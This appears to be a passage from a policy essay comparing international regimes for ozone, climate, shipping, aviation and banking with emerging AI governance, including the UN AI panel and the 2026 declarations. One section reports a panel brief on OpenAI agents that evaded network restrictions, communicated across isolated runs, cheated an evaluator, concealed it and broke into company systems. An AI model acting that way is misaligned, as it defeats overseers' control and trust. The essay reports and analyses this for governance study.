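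The technology panel draws many members from companies that made or used the chemicals, because those companies knew which substitutes worked. The risk of bias was tolerable partly because companies with a substitute to sell had reason to challenge companies without one. The basic facts about the hazard also never depended on industry, since any government with the right instruments could measure chlorine compounds in the air.

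It also helped that the ozone panels had to assess only a limited list of chemicals and their replacements, while the IPCC's subject includes almost everything that people burn, build or farm. The ozone panels' record is therefore weak evidence that climate scientists would have achieved more with less government control over their text.

### Do governments listen?

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence states. In a 1992 article he described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals who are recognised as competent on a subject and whose claims to policy-relevant knowledge carry authority. Its members share the values that motivate them, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Economists who agree on method but want different policies would not qualify.

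Governments that face a complicated new problem may not know what their interests are, so they turn to experts to describe the problem and suggest what to do. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international agencies, and their view becomes part of routine policy. Haas's main case comes from his earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean. Countries where marine scientists gained positions in government tended to adopt stronger controls, and Algeria moved from opposing the regional plan to supporting it.

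Critics reply that governments follow expert advice only when it suits their interests. The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that a state's position on an environmental treaty depends largely on how badly the problem hurts it and how much the remedy costs. The ozone negotiations partly support this view. The United States and Britain had access to the same atmospheric science in 1986 and 1987, but the United States pressed for deep cuts in CFCs while Britain, which had a large chemical exporter to protect, resisted.

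In March 1988 a large scientific review found that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within days DuPont, the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them, although it had recently opposed early cuts. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes. Expert findings probably matter much more before governments and companies have worked out where their interests lie than after.

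Advanced AI should then give experts a chance to influence governments, because governments do not agree on whether they are in a race, facing a common danger, or both. But AI may not have an epistemic community in Haas's sense, since its experts disagree about what causes the danger and how large it is.

### Two assessments of AI

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and more than a hundred experts contribute. More than 30 countries, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text.

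The second full edition came out in February 2026. It found that the most capable models had improved quickly in mathematics, coding and independent work, though they still failed at some simple tasks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release.

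Meanwhile, the UN was building its own panel. In September 2024 its advisers asked for one modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Governments agreed to create a panel that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on digital policy. The General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain.

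The panel has 40 members, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals, and no country has more than two. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

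Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a way to guide the panel and more say in nominations, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. The richer countries largely got their way. The panel's secretariat only provides support, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the resolution left out rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them. In the IPCC, member governments set such rules, including those on conflicts of interest and report approval.

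| | Who picks the experts | Governments' power over the text | Time for a full report | Where the findings go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Bureau, from outside nominations | Approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years | Climate treaty talks |
| Ozone panels | Treaty members and panel co-chairs | None | Four years | Decisions on the treaty's controls |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair and writing team, with government-nominated advisers | Comment only | About a year | AI summits |
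| UN panel on AI | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | None | One year | UN Global Dialogue on AI |

### Four months to a first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) found that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the leading models. The panel also warned that nobody had a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

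Ressa also said that the panel had included findings only where there was broad scientific consensus. Members did not have to endorse every point. On several subjects the panel drew no firm conclusion. One study found that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Forecasts of productivity gains differed at least as much. The panel could not say how much AI helps people who want to make biological weapons, or whether the 40-odd kinds of governance instrument already in use achieve anything.

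In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, a shorter report on a single issue. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and summarises an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

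*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, used "loss of control" to mean that people cannot dependably steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. The panel considered OpenAI's neglect of basic security the easy lesson. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. According to the brief, making such a system more capable does not fix this problem and may make it worse, since the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

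### Where the climate comparison strains

AI evidence goes out of date much faster than climate evidence. The panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, that length would grow more than a hundredfold in the time the IPCC took between approving the outline and the summary of its 2021 report. A yearly report with short briefs in between looks like the only workable schedule. This schedule means less checking, and Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

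Even four months can be too slow. The July report's clearest example of AI systems violating safety instructions came from laboratory experiments. When the panel published the report, OpenAI's agents had already been operating outside the laboratory for weeks, and OpenAI did not disclose the breach until later that month.

That delay points to the harder problem that companies hold much of the evidence. They produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 and largely design the tests of their own models. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see what developers choose to share, and the panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Outsiders can sample the air for ozone-destroying chemicals without asking the manufacturer, but they cannot test an unreleased AI model without the developer's cooperation. For the September brief,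 the panel relied on disclosures by the two companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

A panel can include experts from industry, as the ozone regime did. Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology firms. But industry experts on ozone mostly supplied knowledge about substitutes, whereas those on AI work for the firms whose products may be the hazard, and their employers may not let them share what they know with the rest of the panel.

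### Disagreement about the worst cases

The panel's members agree more about what happened at OpenAI than about what it implies. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the second. At the same event, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". According to the brief, some experts find human extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

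The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "likely" means at least 66 per cent, and it can often support the number with physical models and a long record of measurements. Loss of control over AI has no comparable record. Without one, a rule of broad consensus may push the worst possibilities out of the text, as happened in 2007, when the IPCC's headline range for sea-level rise left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet estimate them.

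Some critics think the UN panel has erred in the other direction. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief presented a company's poor security and weak oversight as a mystery about machines. They object to wording that attributes motives to software, such as a passage saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of no reward to benefit the group. They also think the brief pays too little attention to legal liability.

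The panel did say that OpenAI had overlooked basic security, and it discussed liability, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But the emphasis affects what governments should do. If the fault lies in how developers train agents, governments need research and perhaps limits on training. If it lies in how a firm ran its tests, ordinary law may deal with much of the problem. More facts about the incident would narrow the dispute but not settle it.

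### Acting before the evidence is clear

Governments face what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an "evidence dilemma", a term also used in the *International AI Safety Report*. They need evidence to govern AI well, but the panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on ...", while measures taken early may turn out to be useless or needlessly costly.

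International environmental law addresses scientific uncertainty with the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Tecnoandroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* reports that the panel took a similar view in its September brief, holding that governments need not wait for science to explain such incidents in detail before they add protections. That view goes somewhat beyond describing evidence and is in tension with the panel's mandate to avoid prescribing policy. However, the panel issued no formal recommendations and reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

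The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent. Its preamble includes the phrase "precautionary measures", and governments signed it in September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations and worked from models of gradual loss. They could risk being wrong because the treaty began with partial cuts and set a date for reviewing them.

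Precaution is harder to apply to AI than to ozone. The ozone negotiators knew which substances to cut, but governments that wanted to be careful about AI would have to choose between limits on training, release, access and use, with little evidence about which works. Tucker and colleagues would avoid the problem by holding companies liable for misconduct, which doesn't require agreement about catastrophic risk. The panel replies in the brief that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for any one firm to cover.

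## Writing rules and revising them as technology changes

The negotiators of the 1987 ozone treaty could act on incomplete evidence partly because they had included a quick way to tighten the treaty later. Many treaties have no such procedure. Ordinarily an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification often requires a vote in parliament.

Requiring governments to formally accept each amendment can stop a treaty from keeping up with technology. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), most amendments took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted them. Governments adopted amendments in six of the years between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect, mostly because too few governments got round to sending in their acceptances. In the same period, the largest oil tankers more than doubled in size.

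### Framework conventions and protocols

A framework convention sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. For example, members of the Vienna Convention of March 1985 promised to cooperate on ozone research and exchange information, but they did not limit any chemicals until they adopted the Montreal Protocol thirty months later. A member of the convention takes on the protocol's duties only by ratifying the protocol as well, so reluctant governments can stay in the talks while others commit.

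Members of the Montreal Protocol meet every year and can quickly change the timetable for chemicals already on its list through an "adjustment". They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it.

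Governments used both routes in London in June 1990. They replaced the original target of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000, and that adjustment took effect in March 1991. The amendment they agreed at the same meeting covered further chemicals and created a fund for poorer countries, and it took effect in August 1992.

The 1992 UN climate convention has the same structure but lacks the shortcut. Governments adopted its Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. In December 2012 they agreed on a second round of emission cuts, but the amendment containing those cuts didn't take effect until 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

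### Tacit acceptance in shipping

When governments rewrote SOLAS in 1974, they adopted a procedure called tacit acceptance, which treats a member's silence on an amendment as consent. Members meeting in a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote and set a deadline for objections at least a year ahead. The amendment fails if, by then, more than a third of the members object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every member that has not objected.

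The process therefore takes at least eighteen months. Governments came close to that minimum after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2002 they adopted a security code that requires ships and ports to assess threats and appoint security officers, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

Such speed can leave a small maritime administration with duties that nobody there has examined, and shipyards cannot adapt to new rules every year. The IMO now brings most SOLAS amendments into force together every four years and keeps the faster route for urgent cases.

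Tacit acceptance also shortens only the time between a vote and the rule taking effect. In October 2025, IMO members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs and other penalties, and members postponed the decision for a year.

### The bargain at Chicago

Aviation's rule-making system came from a conference that achieved only half of its aims. The United States invited its allies and the neutral states to Chicago in November 1944 to settle how civil aircraft would fly between countries after the war. More than fifty states took part. The Soviet Union recalled its delegation while it was travelling there, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and joined the system only in 1970.

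Each state controls its own airspace, so an airline needs permission from every country it crosses or serves. The negotiators divided this permission into five "freedoms":

1. to fly over a country without landing
2. to land there for fuel or repairs
3. to carry passengers and goods there from the airline's home country
4. to carry them back
5. to carry them between two foreign countries on the way

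The United States had most of the world's long-range transport aircraft because its factories had built them during the war while Britain concentrated on bombers and fighters. It wanted airlines to have all five freedoms and to decide how often to fly. Britain had few such aircraft, but its empire contained many of the airfields that American airlines would need. Britain feared that American airlines would take most of the traffic, so it wanted an international authority to allocate routes and control fares. Australia and New Zealand went further and proposed international ownership of the main long-distance services, but the conference rejected their proposal.

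By late November the quarrel had narrowed to the fifth freedom and the number of seats an airline could offer on intermediate legs of a route. President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill that Congress would not feel generous about wartime aid if Britain blocked an agreement, but Churchill did not give way.

The Chicago conference left economic questions out of its main treaty, the Chicago Convention, which governments signed on 7 December 1944. Under the Convention, no scheduled airline may fly over or into a country without that country's permission. Two optional agreements covered the freedoms of the air. Most countries have since joined the one on overflight and refuelling stops, but few joined the one containing all five freedoms, and the United States itself withdrew from it in 1946.

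Britain and the United States settled their dispute in Bermuda in February 1946. They listed the permitted routes, let airlines choose how often to fly, subject to later review, and let the airlines' association set fares, subject to approval by both governments. Other governments copied the pattern in thousands of bilateral deals.

The technical committees in Chicago had a much easier time. They drafted twelve annexes of common rules on matters such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and maps. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to maintain these rules, and ICAO began full operations in 1947.

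Common signals and licences helped every airline, so safety rules resembled the telegraph union's common equipment. Negotiations over routes were a contest for market share. Keeping the two separate prevented the dispute over fares from delaying the safety rules. But for decades governments used the bilateral deals to protect their national airlines from competition, at passengers' expense.

### Aviation standards and the right to differ

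At ICAO, a commission of 19 technical experts drafts each standard and consults governments and industry. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 of the 193 member states, adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect within a few months unless a majority of all member states disapprove. A new standard usually takes about two years from first proposal to adoption.

A state that finds a standard impractical, or prefers its own rule, must tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO passes this on to the other members so foreign airlines and pilots know what to expect. When ICAO raised the age limit for airline captains from 60 to 65 in November 2006, the United States kept its limit of 60 for its own airlines for another year. Over the high seas, where no state has jurisdiction, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exception.

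The standards still have force despite this freedom to differ, because members need not recognise one another's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences unless the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum. A state that falls below it risks having its airlines turned away abroad. Some states fall short without telling anyone, which is one reason ICAO began auditing its members.

After the 2001 attacks, aviation rules changed faster than shipping rules. The Council adopted a standard on cockpit doors in March 2002, six months after the hijackings. By November 2003, large passenger aircraft had to have doors that resist gunfire and forced entry.

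### Bank rules without a treaty

Bank supervisors set international standards without a treaty. In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt while markets in New York were still open, and foreign banks that had already paid it in German marks did not receive the dollars they were owed. The central bank governors of ten rich countries responded by setting up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its members, central banks and supervisory agencies, decide by consensus. Under the committee's charter its decisions have no legal force, but each member is expected to write them into its national rules.

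In July 1988 the committee agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital (shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses) worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the ratio, although most had no seat on the committee. They had reason to do so because the United States and Britain had already agreed on a capital rule in January 1987, and other governments could expect the two to apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. A bank that fell short might also have to pay more to borrow.

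The committee's later rules are far longer, and members have been slower to apply them. It completed the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis in December 2017 and eventually set January 2023 as the starting date. The European Union, Britain and the United States all missed that date. In 2014 the committee's reviewers had graded the EU's earlier capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept the provisions they criticised.

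### Commitment against speed

The Basel rules are soft law, meaning standards, codes and declarations that guide conduct without legal force. Abbott and Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that the strength of a commitment depends not only on legal force but also on precision and on whether a third party has the authority to interpret the text. An accountant can work out whether a bank meets the non-binding Basel ratio, whereas the Vienna Convention is binding but so vague that a state could hardly break it.

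Soft law is quicker mainly because it avoids ratification. The Paris Agreement on climate change combines hard and soft law. Its members have a legal duty to submit targets but no legal duty to achieve them. This let the United States join by presidential decision, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though it has since left twice. The agreement took effect within eleven months, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years.

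A binding treaty does not guarantee that states will stay in it. Canada was on course to miss its Kyoto target when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and it left a year later. Ratification adds largely domestic constraints. The treaty's obligations often become national law, which officials have to apply and courts may enforce. A government that wants out also has to withdraw publicly, whereas it can let a soft commitment lapse without announcing it.

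Soft law seems to work best when those who depart from it would suffer for it anyway, as a bank does when foreign regulators distrust it. It does less to prevent free riding, because a state that saves money by ignoring a declaration loses little beyond some goodwill. Soft law can also test rules before they become binding. From 1989, two UN agencies ran a voluntary scheme that let importing governments refuse shipments of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and in 1998 governments turned it into the binding Rotterdam Convention.

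### What governments and companies have agreed on AI

In September 2026, 135 leaders raised AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Nearly everything they have agreed so far is soft law.

| Text or forum | Main content | Who signed | Who stayed out | Binding? |
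|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shared recognition of risks from frontier models | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Most states, which Britain had not invited | No |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | Cooperation among AI safety institutes; a plan for shared risk thresholds | The EU and, for the thresholds, more than two dozen countries | China | No |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Human rights duties in the use of AI | The EU, the US, Britain, Canada, Japan and others | China, India, Russia | Yes, for states that ratify |
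| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Shared benefits; voluntary security measures | 86 countries, including the US and China, and two international organisations | No leading AI power | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, first held July 2026 | Discussion and exchange of practice | Nobody; open to all UN members | Not applicable | No |
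| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing before release, incident reports, a possible new institution | Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission at launch | The US, China, Britain, France | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | President Trump and six US companies | All other governments; Microsoft | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | Nine countries and nine companies on the first full list | The US, China, Google, Meta | No |
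| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Talks on a common risk framework; money for poorer countries | Issued by the summit; no list of signatories | No known US or Chinese commitment | No |

The one treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Countries that join the treaty must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, assess the risks, and give people a way to complain. For private companies, each country may either apply the treaty's duties directly or take other measures. The treaty leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it sets no limits on frontier models. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. A government that has signed but not ratified has promised only not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

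### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley signatories agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Computer Weekly reported. Six months later in Seoul, more than two dozen countries committed to developing shared risk thresholds for frontier models, according to Klovig Skelton (2024). In parallel, sixteen companies each promised to define in advance the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below their limits. The governments' declaration, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, noted the companies' commitments and backed the new safety institutes.

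The shared thresholds have not appeared. The mood had changed by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that the summit's statement dealt with access, market concentration and sustainability as much as with safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

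The United States did sign in New Delhi a year later. The day before the declaration came out, the chief US delegate, Michael Kratsios, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The text contained no concrete commitments, so signing required little of Washington. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that such wide endorsement showed that the industry approved of the agenda. In the same report, Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He thought the most important thing was that there were any commitments at all, and he wanted countries to build binding ones on them.

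Russell's hope has a precedent in the Rotterdam Convention, but the AI summits have mostly not worked that way. The voluntary chemicals scheme had a fixed procedure that officials followed year after year. The summits change host, theme and text each time, and no host has had to account for what governments promised at the previous one. The clearest result is what happened to the Seoul thresholds.

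The UN has tried to provide more continuity with its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created so that all governments and other interested parties can discuss cooperation. The Dialogue does not adopt rules, and its main achievement so far is attendance. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the first meeting in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

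### Four texts in ten weeks

After the summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken out of test environments, governments and companies produced four texts between 21 September and 23 November 2026.

Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not specify those thresholds, and it cannot itself make testing mandatory. More than 30 countries have since backed it.

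The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. The slow treaties described above support the group's point about timing. But national enforcement reaches only companies within a government's jurisdiction, and most of the countries that signed the call have no leading developer to prosecute.

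Eight days after the call, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Under the accord, developers of frontier models are to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. Among other things, companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

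Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Without an agreed standard, an audit may be little more than the auditor's opinion. The accord does cover several of the companies that train the most capable models, which no summit declaration does in any detail. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

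The Paris Call of 9 November brought governments and companies together in one text, which a treaty between states could not easily do. The text, given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. All parties promise common evaluation methods and a public store of non-sensitive results. But developers need only support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could argue that it already does enough. On incident reporting, part of what the signatories agreed was to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

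*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Paris Call contained no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considered it too weak. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but his government did not sign. Support then grew, and two weeks later President Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders as supporters.

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the last of the four meetings in Bridgetown on 23 November. They called on UN members to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing, transparency and independent evaluation. Guterres wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to finish the work. Berliner Zeitung's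 *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* pointed out that the closing text is a political appeal, not an agreement. Guterres also hopes for about $3 billion for a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the text names no donors.

The US and China both signed the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi, which committed them to the least. Neither signed the September call or the Paris Call, which are more specific. Companies do not always follow their governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. Google and Meta, which had signed commitments at the White House, did not sign it.

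### Keeping AI rules up to date

None of these declarations has a procedure for revision, and governments write a new one instead. The Council of Europe's convention can be amended, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. That is a stricter test than the one the SOLAS amendments of the 1960s failed to meet.

Even the fast procedures look slow compared with the pace of AI development. Tacit acceptance takes at least eighteen months. In that time, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow between six and twenty-two times if it kept growing at the pace the UN's AI panel cites. A capability threshold fixed in a treaty's main text would probably be out of date before the treaty took effect. Following the ozone and shipping treaties, an AI treaty could put the lasting duty, such as testing before release, in its main text and the threshold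 in an annex that members can change by vote. Similarly, the European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law.

The Chicago method of setting disputed questions aside is harder to apply to AI. Aviation negotiators could agree on runway lights without affecting who won the North Atlantic traffic, but months of compulsory testing would affect who leads in AI, so the safety rules are part of the commercial dispute. Countries also follow aviation standards because their aircraft need to land abroad. A government could similarly require AI models to meet common standards before entering its market, and Macron proposed something like this at Bridgetown, but once a model's weights are freely downloadable, people can run it without the developer's involvement.

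Voting rules would be contentious too. Shipping states that together have half of the world's tonnage can block an IMO amendment, which helped make majority voting acceptable to them. A similar rule based on compute would let the United States block any change alone, but not China, which has a far smaller share of the largest known AI clusters. One vote per country would treat the two equally, but states with no frontier developers could then outvote both.

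## Getting states to join: money, technology and trade penalties

A treaty's voting rules affect only the states that have joined it, and Barrett's model suggests that many states do best by staying outside while others pay. Negotiators can change that incentive by paying a reluctant state, sharing technology with it, giving it more time, or restricting its trade if it stays out. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, came to use all four.

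### The parts of the Montreal Protocol

The treaty first covered five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use and then halve it by the end of the century. Later meetings added chemicals and brought the dates forward, so rich countries had to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996. They then had until 2020 to give up nearly all HCFCs, the milder chemicals that replaced many CFCs, and developing countries have until 2030.

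Governments made many of these changes by adjustment, which needs no new ratifications. In 2007, for example, they brought the developing countries' deadline for phasing out HCFCs forward from 2040 to 2030. A government that joined therefore took on duties that others could later tighten. Developing countries could accept this because an adjustment can pass by vote only if a majority of them support it.

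Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could wait ten years before making the cuts. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), they could also increase their use in the meantime. The delay seemed fair because rich countries had caused most of the damage, and it allowed poorer countries to switch after others had paid to develop the substitutes. But China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people and expected to need many refrigerators, still stayed out in 1987 and asked for money and technology.

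At a 1990 meeting in London, governments set up the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries pay into the Fund, which covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra amount a country spends because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory has to replace the machines that blow CFCs into insulating foam, the Fund can pay for the new machines and for training repair workers, but not for a bigger factory. The Fund pays less if foreigners own part of the company. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and neither group can outvote the other.

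Rich countries have paid roughly $5 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991. Some of the largest grants were for closing factories. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million, in yearly instalments, to shut down CFC production by 2010. The treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this help, so they could argue for doing less if the money stopped.

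The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and buying refrigerators and air conditioners from them that contained CFCs. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it was making the same cuts. The treaty took effect only once at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so the ban would cover most of the market from the start.

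South Korea, which had been expanding its own CFC production and exported products that used the chemicals, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it cut its CFC use anyway to keep its export markets.

Members have since used trade rules in the same way. In 1997 they banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide, with countries that had not accepted controls on it. In November 2025 they suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading HCFCs with other members.

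### Where the ozone regime stands

The Protocol's 198 parties are the European Union and every state in the UN system. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out worldwide.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals stay in the air for decades. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that if countries kept their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the UN weather agency, WMO. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later date for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*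 (2026) from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

This year's ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists attributed its size to unusual winds around the South Pole. According to NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman, quoted in NOAA (2026), the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

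The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs and do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment has been ratified by 176 of the 198 parties. Members must stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033, which gives the other 22 a further reason to ratify.

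However, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that only $360 million of this was new and the rest was left over. According to allAfrica, the treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The United States and Australia had argued in July that the previous round gave developing countries far more than they needed. The $335 million left unspent gives that argument some support, though money can also go unspent because small administrations are slow to use it.

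### Treaty design or cheap substitutes?

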